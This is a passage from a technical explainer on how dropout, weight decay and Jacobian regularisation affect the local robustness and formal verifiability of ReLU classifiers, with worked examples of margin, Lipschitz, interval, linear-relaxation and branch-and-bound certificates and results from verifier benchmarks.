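# How dropout, weight decay and Jacobian penalties affect the local robustness and verifiability of neural networks

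## What has to be proved, and what a regulariser can change

A neural network classifier computes a score for each possible class of an input, such as an image, and outputs the class with the highest score. The classifier is locally robust at an input if every other input within a stated distance gets the same class. Testing cannot prove this, because each test covers one input and even a small neighbourhood of an image contains too many variants to try. A verifier is a program that analyses the whole neighbourhood at once. It proves local robustness, finds a counterexample, or stops without a result.

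Regularisation is any change to training that discourages overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples well but new examples badly. The familiar forms are dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. A Jacobian penalty directly targets the network's sensitivity to its input by keeping the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the input small.

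Smoothness, resistance to attack and provable robustness are different properties of a neural network. A smooth network's decision boundary can still lie so close to an input that a tiny change to the input alters the predicted class. A network can also resist every known attack while verifiers can prove almost nothing about its robustness.

### Scores and margins

Most of the work on verification concerns ReLU networks. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, describe the basic form: each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and replaces negative results by zero. With $h_0 = x$ for the input,

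$$h_i = \max(0,\; W_i h_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad f(x) = W_L h_{L-1} + b_L .$$

The operation $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the ReLU, and the entries of $h_1,\dots,h_{L-1}$ are the hidden units. The last layer has no ReLU, and its output $f(x)$ is the list of class scores. A softmax usually turns these scores into probabilities, but it preserves their order, so the predicted class depends only on the raw scores.

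The margin is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

If the correct class scores 4.1 and the runner-up 3.2, the margin is 0.9. A positive margin means a correct answer.

Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is a single linear map plus a constant. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) treats a ReLU network as a function that splits the input space into regions and applies one such map on each. The slope is constant inside a region and can jump at the border.

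### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a classifier fail. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such inputs as examples with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". They argued that the cause was the networks' linear behaviour, rather than nonlinearity and overfitting, as early explanations had suggested.

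The linear explanation is that adversarial examples arise because many small changes to the input add up. If a score is $w \cdot x$ and an attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score increases by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With thousands of pixels, this sum can be large even when each change is invisible. If this is the main cause of adversarial examples, there is no particular reason to expect methods that reduce overfitting to prevent them as well.

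"Small" needs a measure. Two are standard for a change $\delta$:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is the limit on the size of the change $\delta$, measured in whichever norm is in use. The largest-change norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ limits each pixel separately, so every pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$ at the same time. The Euclidean norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ limits the pixels jointly, so an attacker can make small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few. With two pixels, the permitted changes fill a square in the largest-change norm and a disc in the Euclidean norm.

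Local robustness at $x$ then means that $x+\delta$ gets the same predicted class as $x$ for every $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$. For a correctly classified input, this amounts to

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} m(x+\delta) > 0 .$$

A verifier has to prove this inequality by finding a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum margin, while an attack searches for a $\delta$ that makes the margin negative. Neither task is easy, because the exact problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A verifier that guarantees a definite answer can need exponential time in the worst case, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

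### Slope at a point and slope over a region

Whether the margin survives depends on how fast the scores change. The Jacobian collects all the rates of change at one input:

$$J_{c,i}(x) = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For ten classes and 784 pixels, the Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of 10 rows and 784 columns. A small change $\delta$ in the input changes the scores by about $J(x)\,\delta$. In a ReLU network, this is exact as long as $x+\delta$ stays in the same linear region as $x$.

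The usual measure of the Jacobian's size is the Frobenius norm $\lVert J\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Novak and colleagues show that if each pixel receives independent random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared change in the output is about $\sigma^2 \lVert J\rVert_F^2$, so the norm measures average sensitivity. They apply this to the softmax probabilities, but the algebra is the same for raw scores. The norm is also an upper bound on the Euclidean slope at $x$ in any direction. These properties hold at $x$ itself, but robustness concerns the neighbourhood around $x$.

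The local Lipschitz constant covers the neighbourhood. Over a region $X$ around the input it is

$$L(f,X) = \sup_{u \neq v \,\in\, X} \frac{\lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert}{\lVert u-v\rVert},$$

the steepest rate at which the output can change between any two points of the region. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that this equals the largest Jacobian norm anywhere in the region, where the norm is the steepest slope in any direction. Their result covers ReLU networks despite the kinks between linear regions; at a kink, one takes the Jacobians of nearby smooth points and their mixtures.

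Taking $X$ to be the whole input space gives the global Lipschitz constant. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) treats it as the measure of worst-case sensitivity. This constant is often too coarse for judging robustness near a particular input. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) points out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large areas and changes sharply between classes. The classifier's global constant reflects only the sharp transitions, which may be far from the input being studied.

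Slope matters only relative to the margin, which is the score gap between the predicted class and a rival. For a linear classifier, Hein and Andriushchenko give the exact distance from an input to the nearest change of answer as the margin divided by its slope, using the rival for which this is smallest. Suppose there are two classes and two pixels, and the margin changes as $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and is currently 1. In the Euclidean norm the slope is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so the answer holds for any change shorter than 0.2. If we instead measure a change by the most it alters any one pixel, the slope is $3+4=7$ and the safe distance is about 0.14.

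Halving every weight and constant halves both the slope and the margin, so the safe distances don't change. A regulariser that shrinks slope and margin in the same proportion makes the network smoother but no more robust. This is why a drop in the Jacobian norm or the Lipschitz constant is weak evidence of added robustness without the margins.

### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share on which the network is both correct and locally robust at the chosen radius. People want to know true robust accuracy, but computing it exactly is generally infeasible for networks of useful size, so they compute upper and lower bounds instead.

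Attacked accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a specified attack, supplies the upper end. A successful attack shows that the network is not robust at that input. A failed attack shows only that this attack failed, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the consequence explicit: stronger attacks cause more errors and so give a lower, tighter upper limit. Certified accuracy supplies the lower end. It counts the inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has completed a proof, and it leaves out any robust input on which the verifier gave up. Hence

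$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{attacked} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

The last step assumes that the attacker may also leave the input unchanged. The ordering also provides a check on the software, because an attacked accuracy below the certified accuracy on the same inputs would mean that a certificate is wrong. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares its certificates with a strong attack for this reason.

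*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested one network on 300 images of handwritten digits, of which it classified 297 correctly. At a largest-change radius of 0.2, 258 were still classified correctly under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss. The paper's own verifier proved 250 of them robust, so true robust accuracy on the 300 images lies between 83.3% and 86.0%, with eight images undecided. A second verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved only 245 robust on the same network. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network.

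The bracket can also be so wide that it is almost useless. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network on attacked images that kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. They put its certified accuracy at about zero because α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images within a 1,000-second limit. Ten images is a small sample, but it is enough to show that resistance to attack does not guarantee a proof of robustness.

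Certified accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, because a classifier that gives every input the same answer is locally robust everywhere, at any radius. Some of the text classifiers in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) collapsed to a constant answer during training aimed at certification, and their certified accuracy equalled their clean accuracy. Too much regularisation of any kind pushes a classifier towards this collapse, so certified accuracy needs to be reported with clean accuracy.

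### The datasets and the usual radii

Two image datasets dominate this literature. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it has 3,072 input values, compared with 784 for an MNIST image. The CIFAR-10 classes are also much harder to tell apart.

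With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual largest-change radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Melis and colleagues use all four. At a radius of 8/255, each colour value can change by up to 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. At 0.3, each pixel can change by up to 30% of the range from black to white, which is tolerable only because MNIST digits are close to pure black and white.

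Radii in different norms cannot be compared directly. On CIFAR-10, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a largest-change radius of 8/255, about 0.031, for one defence and a Euclidean radius of 0.25 for another. Although 0.25 is the larger number, changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, about seven times the Euclidean radius.

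Preprocessing also changes slopes and radii, so anyone comparing them across papers has to check the input scale first. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, subtract 0.1307 from each MNIST pixel and divide by 0.3081 before training. On that scale a raw radius of 0.1 becomes 0.32, and every entry of the Jacobian shrinks to about 31% of its value on raw pixels.

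### Three regularisers, one formula each

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy, averaged over small batches of examples. Weight decay adds a term for the size of the weights $\theta$:

$$\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{WD}}}{2} \sum_k \theta_k^2 .$$

Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, this is the same as multiplying every weight by $1-\eta\lambda_{\mathrm{WD}}$ at each step. The term does not depend on the input, so it shrinks the weights by the same factor whatever the data.

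Dropout adds no term. It changes the hidden units $h_k$ while the network trains:

$$\tilde h_k = \frac{r_k}{1-p}\, h_k, \qquad r_k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Hinton, Srivastava and Krizhevsky (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, used $p = 0.5$ and randomly chose which units to omit each time a training example was presented, so that no unit could rely on particular others being present. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe the procedure as sampling from an exponential number of thinned networks. At test time all units are active. The division by $1-p$, a common modern convention, keeps the average input to the next layer the same in training and testing.

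The Jacobian penalty adds the average squared Frobenius norm over the $N$ training inputs in the batch:

$$\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{JR}}}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert J(x_n)\rVert_F^2 .$$

For a linear model the Jacobian is simply the weight matrix, and Hoffman and colleagues note that their penalty then reduces exactly to weight decay. Hidden layers separate the two. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is a product,

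$$J(x) = W_L\, D_{L-1}(x)\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1 ,$$

where each $D_i(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every hidden unit that is active at $x$ and a 0 for every inactive one. Weight decay shrinks the factors $W_i$ one by one. Dropout zeroes further diagonal entries at random during training. The Jacobian penalty acts on the finished product, though only at the training inputs, and small factors are neither the only way to a small product nor always the cheapest in accuracy.

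The strengths of weight decay, dropout and the Jacobian penalty are on unrelated scales. For MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues set them to $\lambda_{\mathrm{WD}} = 0.0005$, $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{JR}} = 0.01$ respectively, but we can't tell from these values which regulariser constrains the network most.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, hold that weight decay and dropout do not work properly against adversarial examples, whereas dedicated penalties such as the Jacobian one help. Their judgement is about attacks, but someone who has to deliver a certificate also needs to know which of these regularisers, and at what strength, gives a network that a verifier can certify at the required radius without losing too much clean accuracy.

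## Computing a certificate, and the network properties that decide whether it succeeds

A certificate is a proof of local robustness, and most methods obtain one by computing a lower bound on the margin within the perturbation radius. A positive bound completes the proof, but a network with a negative bound may still be robust, because the bound may be too loose to show it.

### A network to check by hand

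Take two input values, two hidden units and no added constants:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad m=h_1-h_2 .$$

Here $h_1$ is the score of the correct class and $h_2$ the score of its only rival. At the input $(1,\,0.5)$ the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 1. While both units are active, $x_1$ cancels and the margin is $2x_2$, so lowering $x_2$ by $\epsilon$ reduces the margin by $2\epsilon$ and changing $x_1$ does not affect it. If the second unit switches off, the margin becomes $x_1+x_2$, which is at least $1.5-2\epsilon$. The smallest margin within radius $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is therefore $1-2\epsilon$, and the exact robust radius is 0.5. The two classes tie at the input $(1,\,0)$, which is at that distance.

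### Dividing the margin by the slope

Hein and Andriushchenko derived a certificate that needs only the margin and a bound on the slope. Let $c$ be the predicted class, and let $g_j = f_c - f_j$ be its lead over a rival $j$. Moving from $x$ to $x+\delta$ in a straight line changes the lead by the sum of the slopes along the way:

$$g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla g_j(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt .$$

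By Hölder's inequality, the integral cannot be lower than $-\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ times the largest value of $\lVert\nabla g_j\rVert_q$ on the path, where $1/p+1/q=1$. For changes in the largest-change norm, the matching size of the gradient is the sum of its absolute entries. The Euclidean norm is its own match. Suppose now that $L_j(R)$ is the largest gradient size anywhere within distance $R$ of $x$. Then the class cannot change for any $\delta$ shorter than

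$$\min\left\{ R,\;\; \min_{j\ne c} \frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_j(R)} \right\}.$$

The certificate is capped at $R$ because the slope bound holds only inside that ball. A small $R$ limits the certificate directly, while a large $R$ may include steeper parts of the function, so one picks the $R$ that gives the largest certificate.

The theorem assumes a smooth classifier, and Hein and Andriushchenko applied it to a smoothed version of the ReLU. Jordan and Dimakis's result on slopes at kinks extends the argument to ordinary ReLU networks. In the hand-worked network, the margin's gradient is $(0,2)$ when both units are active and $(1,1)$ when the second is off. The absolute values of the entries sum to 2 in both cases, so the certificate is $1/2$, which is the exact radius.

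The theorem uses the gradient of the difference between two scores, which here certifies a larger radius than bounding each score separately. The separate scores have gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, each of size 2, so adding their bounds would give a slope of 4 and certify a radius of only 0.25.

The remaining step is to find $L_j(R)$, the steepest slope in a whole region. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a bound for networks with one hidden layer that was up to eight times smaller than the global bound. They note that the computation their technique requires grows rapidly with more layers. For deep networks, people therefore use cruder bounds on the slope, or bound the margin directly.

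### Products of layer norms

The crudest slope bound is the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices. It holds because a ReLU never moves two values further apart, so each layer can stretch a change by at most the norm of its weight matrix. In the largest-change norm, a matrix's norm is its largest row sum of absolute entries, which is 2 for both the first layer of the hand-worked network and its output row $(1,-1)$. The product is 4, which certifies a radius of $1/4$, half the true radius.

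The product is too large because no single input change is the worst case for both hidden units. Lowering both inputs by $\epsilon$ reduces $h_1$ by $2\epsilon$ but leaves $h_2$ unchanged, while raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ by the same amount changes $h_2$ by $2\epsilon$ and leaves $h_1$ unchanged. The choice of norm also matters. In the Euclidean norm, each layer stretches distances by at most $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2, which is exactly the network's slope.

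The gap is much larger in deeper networks. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained convolutional networks on MNIST and compared the product with the steepest slope found by a search. With four layers, the product was 174 and the steepest slope found was 25.5. With ten layers, the figures were 4.5 million and 107.8. The search gives only a lower limit on the maximum slope, so the true gap could be smaller. On small ten-layer networks with two inputs, where a fine grid gives nearly the true maximum, the product was 19,248 and the grid value was about 17.

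They attribute this to misalignment. The product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most becomes, after the ReLUs, the direction that the next layer stretches most. In an idealised case where each layer has one dominant direction, chosen at random, each set of ReLUs multiplies the overestimate by about $\pi$. Five layers have four such sets between them, so the product is nearly 100 times too large.

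Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, tightened the product by computing it for the neighbourhood alone. A unit that outputs zero for every input in the neighbourhood passes no change on, so they delete its row from one weight matrix and its column from the next before computing the norms. The resulting product is never larger than the global one. The two are equal in the hand-worked network, where no unit outputs zero throughout the neighbourhood.

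### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation skips the slope and bounds the values themselves. With each input value free to move by $\epsilon$, the quantity $x_1+x_2$ lies between $1.5-2\epsilon$ and $1.5+2\epsilon$, and $x_1-x_2$ lies between $0.5-2\epsilon$ and $0.5+2\epsilon$. The lowest possible margin is then the lowest $h_1$ minus the highest $h_2$:

$$(1.5-2\epsilon)-(0.5+2\epsilon) = 1-4\epsilon .$$

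This is positive only for radii below 0.25. The calculation combines the lowest value of $h_1$ with the highest value of $h_2$, which cannot occur together because the first requires $x_1$ to fall and the second requires it to rise. Reducing each unit to a pair of numbers discards the information that both units depend on $x_1$. But the method is very fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice.

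### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. A ReLU whose input $z$ has a fixed sign throughout the region is already linear and needs no approximation. An unstable ReLU, with $z$ somewhere between $l<0$ and $u>0$, has a bend, and the method encloses it between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

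Substituting these inequalities backwards from the output to the input gives one linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the region. Its minimum over the permitted changes has a simple formula.

In the hand-worked network, both units are stable up to a radius of 0.25, so the bound equals the true minimum, $1-2\epsilon$. Beyond 0.25, the second unit becomes unstable and the bound becomes $1.25-3\epsilon$. At radius 0.3, the bound is 0.35 and the true minimum is 0.40. The method certifies robustness at all radii below about 0.417, compared with 0.25 for intervals.

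The error comes from the gap between the upper line and the ReLU. This gap is largest at $z=0$, where it equals $-lu/(u-l)$. For an interval centred on zero, that is a quarter of the interval's width. Wider intervals make more units unstable and increase the error from each unstable unit.

### Branch and bound

When the relaxation fails, a verifier can split the problem into cases. At radius 0.45, the relaxed bound for the hand-worked network is $-0.1$, which proves nothing. The margin is at least $1-2\epsilon = 0.1$ if the second unit is active and at least $1.5-2\epsilon = 0.6$ if it is inactive. Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover every input, so one split completes the proof. The same split works for every radius below 0.5.

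With $k$ unstable units there can be $2^k$ cases, which is over a billion for 30 units. Branch and bound avoids examining most of them. It computes a relaxed bound for each case it examines, drops the case if the bound is positive, and splits it further otherwise. The number of cases examined therefore depends on the tightness of the bounds as well as on the number of unstable units.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it runs linear relaxation on graphics processors and tunes the relaxation by gradient ascent (the α part). Each case assumes that a given unit is on or off, and the verifier uses that assumption when computing the bounds (the β part). It came first of seven tools in the competition. NeuralSAT, which came second, uses a technique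 from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of on and off units is impossible, it learns a rule that excludes similar combinations.

In practice the search runs under a time limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a typical example, gives α,β-CROWN 45 seconds of branch and bound per query and reports unfinished queries as unknown.

### Star sets

The NNV tool follows the whole set of possible values through the network. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all points

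$$c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \quad\text{with}\quad P\alpha \le q ,$$

that is, a centre $c$, some directions $v_i$, and linear limits on how far one may go along them. For the hand-worked network the centre is $(1,0.5)$, the directions are the two input axes, and the limits are $|\alpha_1|\le\epsilon$ and $|\alpha_2|\le\epsilon$. (These $\alpha$ are positions in the set, unrelated to the slopes in the relaxation above.) After the first layer's weights, the two quantities entering the ReLUs are $1.5+\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ and $0.5+\alpha_1-\alpha_2$. Both use the same $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, so nothing that interval bounds throw away is lost here.

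At an unstable ReLU, exact analysis splits the star in two. One part adds the constraint $\alpha_1-\alpha_2\ge-0.5$ and leaves the second unit unchanged. The other adds the opposite constraint and sets the unit to zero. A linear program then finds the lowest margin in each part. The number of stars can double at every unstable unit, so it can grow exponentially, as in branch and bound. Approximate analysis keeps a single star and bounds the ReLU between straight lines.

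Tumlin and colleagues compared the two versions on 40 queries about networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Exact stars proved 17 and reached the 900-second time limit on another 17. Approximate stars proved 19 and took less than a second on average. Interval bounds, as implemented in a commercial library, proved none. On 30 queries about convolutional image classifiers, which are harder to verify, approximate stars also proved none, so the ranking does not carry over to those networks.

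### Computing the steepest slope exactly

Jordan and Dimakis's algorithm, LipMIP, finds the exact local Lipschitz constant for small networks. It writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which a solver maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints and some variables must be 0 or 1. Each ReLU gets one such variable, which is 1 if the unit is active. One group of constraints reproduces the network's forward calculation and ties each variable to the sign of its unit's input. Another reproduces the backward calculation of the gradient, in which an inactive unit passes back a gradient of zero. The solver then searches the on-off patterns that occur in the region for the one with the largest gradient.

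For the hand-worked network, the gradient is $(1,1)-a_2\,(1,-1)$, with $a_2$ equal to 0 or 1. Both values give a size of 2, so the solver returns 2. The solver's running time is exponential in the worst case, but it still returns a valid upper bound if stopped early. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant even to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension.

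The errors of faster methods were measured against LipMIP on networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. In a neighbourhood of radius 0.1, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average. The linear relaxation of the same program took about a quarter of a second and overestimated the slope by 39%. The product of the layers' norms, rescaled to fit the norm, overestimated it by 213%, and by 997% on a synthetic dataset.

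CLEVER, which estimates the slope by sampling, was 37% too low on the digits. Underestimating the slope is more serious for a certificate than overestimating it, because dividing the margin by too small a slope gives a radius that is too large, here by more than half. The resulting claim of robustness may be false.

Even the exact Lipschitz constant gives only a lower bound on the robust radius, because the network may be steepest where no short path to another class crosses. LipMIP is mainly useful as a reference, including for the effect of regularisers on small networks.

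### Four quantities that a regulariser can move

Small edits to the hand-worked network show what training can change. The table gives the margin and slope at $(1,0.5)$, the radius beyond which a ReLU becomes unstable, and the radius up to which each method succeeds.

| Network | Margin | Slope | Unstable beyond | Interval bounds prove | Linear relaxation proves | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
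| Original | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Add 0.5 to the correct score | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Halve both scores, then add 0.5 to the correct one | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Add 0.5 inside the second ReLU and 0.5 to the correct score | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Replace the margin by $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$ | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A larger margin or a smaller slope makes the network more robust, so every method can certify a larger radius. The last two edits leave the exact radius at 0.5 and change only how much of it a verifier can prove. Shifting the second ReLU away from its bend makes that unit stable, so linear relaxation proves the full radius without splitting. This shift doesn't improve the interval bounds, which are loose because they miss the cancellation of $x_1$. Replacing the two units with one removes the cancellation and makes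 even the interval bounds exact.

A regulariser can therefore help a verifier by raising the margin, lowering the slope, reducing the number of unstable ReLUs, or tightening the bounds. Uniform shrinking leaves the safe distances unchanged, and it does not help the verifier either. If we halve all the first-layer weights of the original network, the second unit still becomes unstable at 0.25, and every radius in the first row stays the same.

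In a trained network, the four quantities rarely change one at a time. A penalty that narrows the intervals entering the ReLUs tends to reduce both instability and looseness, but it may also shrink the margin. Some training losses target unstable ReLUs directly.

### Robust networks that verifiers could not certify

When a verifier times out on an ordinary trained network, the network's robustness remains unknown. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoided this problem by building networks whose robustness follows from their design. They tested five verifiers on 225 such instances, allowing 600 seconds per instance. The robustness labels for 22 of the instances, which use polynomials instead of ReLUs, rest on a numerical search rather than a proof.

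One of their designs uses pairs of ReLUs that receive the same signal $s$ with different constants added. The unit with the larger constant outputs at least as much as its partner, so the difference is never negative. The correct class's score is a positive constant plus the average of these differences, and all other scores are zero, so the network classifies every input correctly, at any radius.

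A verifier that treats the two units separately cannot detect this. If $s$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and the constants are 0.1 and $-0.1$, the outputs range from 0 to 1.1 and from 0 to 0.9. Interval bounds then give a lower bound of $-0.9$ on their difference, although its true minimum is 0. None of the five verifiers verified more than 36 of the 46 networks built this way.

α,β-CROWN proved 193 of the 225 networks robust and ran out of time on the other 32. Excluding the polynomial networks, it proved 177 of 203, so it failed on about one in eight of the networks that are certain to be robust. NeuralSAT proved 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum just over 100. Marabou and nnenum had lower totals partly because they lacked features needed to process many of the networks. Troxell and colleagues ran every tool on CPUs, which probably slowed those designed for GPUs.

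All five verifiers proved all 50 instances of another design, a convolutional network in which every block shrinks changes by a fixed factor. Its robustness comes from small layer norms, which make the product bound tight enough to be useful. The result shows that two equally robust networks can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. These networks are artificial, with constant scores for the wrong classes, so shrinking the layers of a trained classifier might not work as well.

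Some verifiers also gave wrong answers. Three reported counterexamples for some robust networks, and Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerance, for example when the radius was 99.9% of the exact one. In separate tests on non-robust networks, one widely used verifier classified some as robust because, when it checked several ways the property could fail, it reported only the result of the last check. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

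To explain the timeouts, Troxell and colleagues measured several properties of each instance and kept five: the smallest margin found by sampling, the looseness of interval bounds relative to that margin, the fraction of unstable units, the variety of gradients in the region, and the number of input values over which the slope is spread. These properties interact. For example, a high fraction of unstable units had little effect on timeouts when the slope was concentrated on few inputs.

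They also tried the size of the gradient, an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, and the ratio of that constant to the margin. They dropped all three because the estimates were noisy and depended on the scale of the scores, and because the margin and the looseness of the bounds were more directly related to whether verification succeeded. A regulariser that reduces the measured slope therefore does not necessarily make the network easier to verify.

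## Using weight decay: what smaller weights do and do not guarantee

Weight decay keeps a network's weights small, which limits how quickly its output can change as its input changes. This limit is usually far too loose to certify robustness, and a lower slope does not help if the margin shrinks in proportion. Weight decay can still make a network more robust, because it changes which function the network learns.

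### From small weights to a bound on the slope

The sum of squared weights in one layer is the square of its Frobenius norm, $\lVert W_i\rVert_F$. The most that the layer can stretch a Euclidean distance is its spectral norm, $\lVert W_i\rVert_2$, which never exceeds the Frobenius norm. Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, use the product of the layer norms to connect weight decay to the global Lipschitz constant. For a ReLU network with $k$ layers and a total of $S$ over all squared weights, the full chain is

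$$L(f)\;\le\;\prod_{i=1}^{k}\lVert W_i\rVert_2\;\le\;\prod_{i=1}^{k}\lVert W_i\rVert_F\;\le\;\left(\frac{S}{k}\right)^{k/2}.$$

The last step holds because, for a fixed total, the product is largest when every layer has an equal share. Halving $S$ in a ten-layer network lowers the final bound by a factor of 32.

In the hand-worked network, the squared weights sum to 4 in the first layer and 2 in the output row, so $S=6$. The chain becomes $2\le 2\le 2.83\le 3$, and its final value, 3, is a good bound on the true slope of 2.

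In deep networks, both inequalities are much looser, and the slack multiplies from layer to layer. For the first inequality, Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network has a product in the millions but a measured slope of about 100. The second adds more slack because the Frobenius norm includes the stretch in every direction, while the spectral norm is only the largest stretch. For a square layer of $n \times n$ independent random weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, the Frobenius norm is about $n\sigma$ and the spectral norm about $2\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. With 256 units, the Frobenius norm is therefore about eight times the spectral norm. Over ten such layers, the product of the Frobenius norms is more than a billion times the product of the spectral norms.

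Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, derive a bound from the widths and weight sizes alone. For independent Gaussian weights, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j ,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of its weights. With 256 units throughout, each layer contributes $32\sigma_j$, so the bound grows exponentially with depth unless the weights have a standard deviation below $1/32$.

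This formula gives larger bounds for wider networks, whereas Abuduweili and Liu measured smaller Lipschitz constants in wider networks. The results differ because the formula holds $\sigma_j$ fixed, while Abuduweili and Liu used the usual initialisation, which makes individual weights smaller in wider layers. We can therefore infer little about the Lipschitz constant from the size of the weights without also knowing the width.

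### The rescaling objection

Even an exact slope would not be enough to determine robustness, because shrinking the slope and the margin by the same factor leaves the safe distances unchanged. If we halve the output weights of the hand-worked network, the penalized sum of squared weights falls from 6 to 4.5, the slope from 2 to 1 and the margin from 1 to 0.5. The robust radius stays at 0.5.

The training loss, however, does depend on the scale. For two classes, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and halving the output weights raises it from about 0.31 to 0.47 for a point with margin $m = 1$. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) accept the rescaling objection but argue that limiting the weights matters during training, because it changes how the loss distributes its penalties over the training points.

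### How the loss moves the boundary

Galloway and colleagues start from a linear classifier with weight vector $w$. If $d$ is the signed distance from a training point to the decision boundary, positive on the correct side, then the point's margin is $\lVert w\rVert_2\, d$ and its loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert_2\, d}\right).$$

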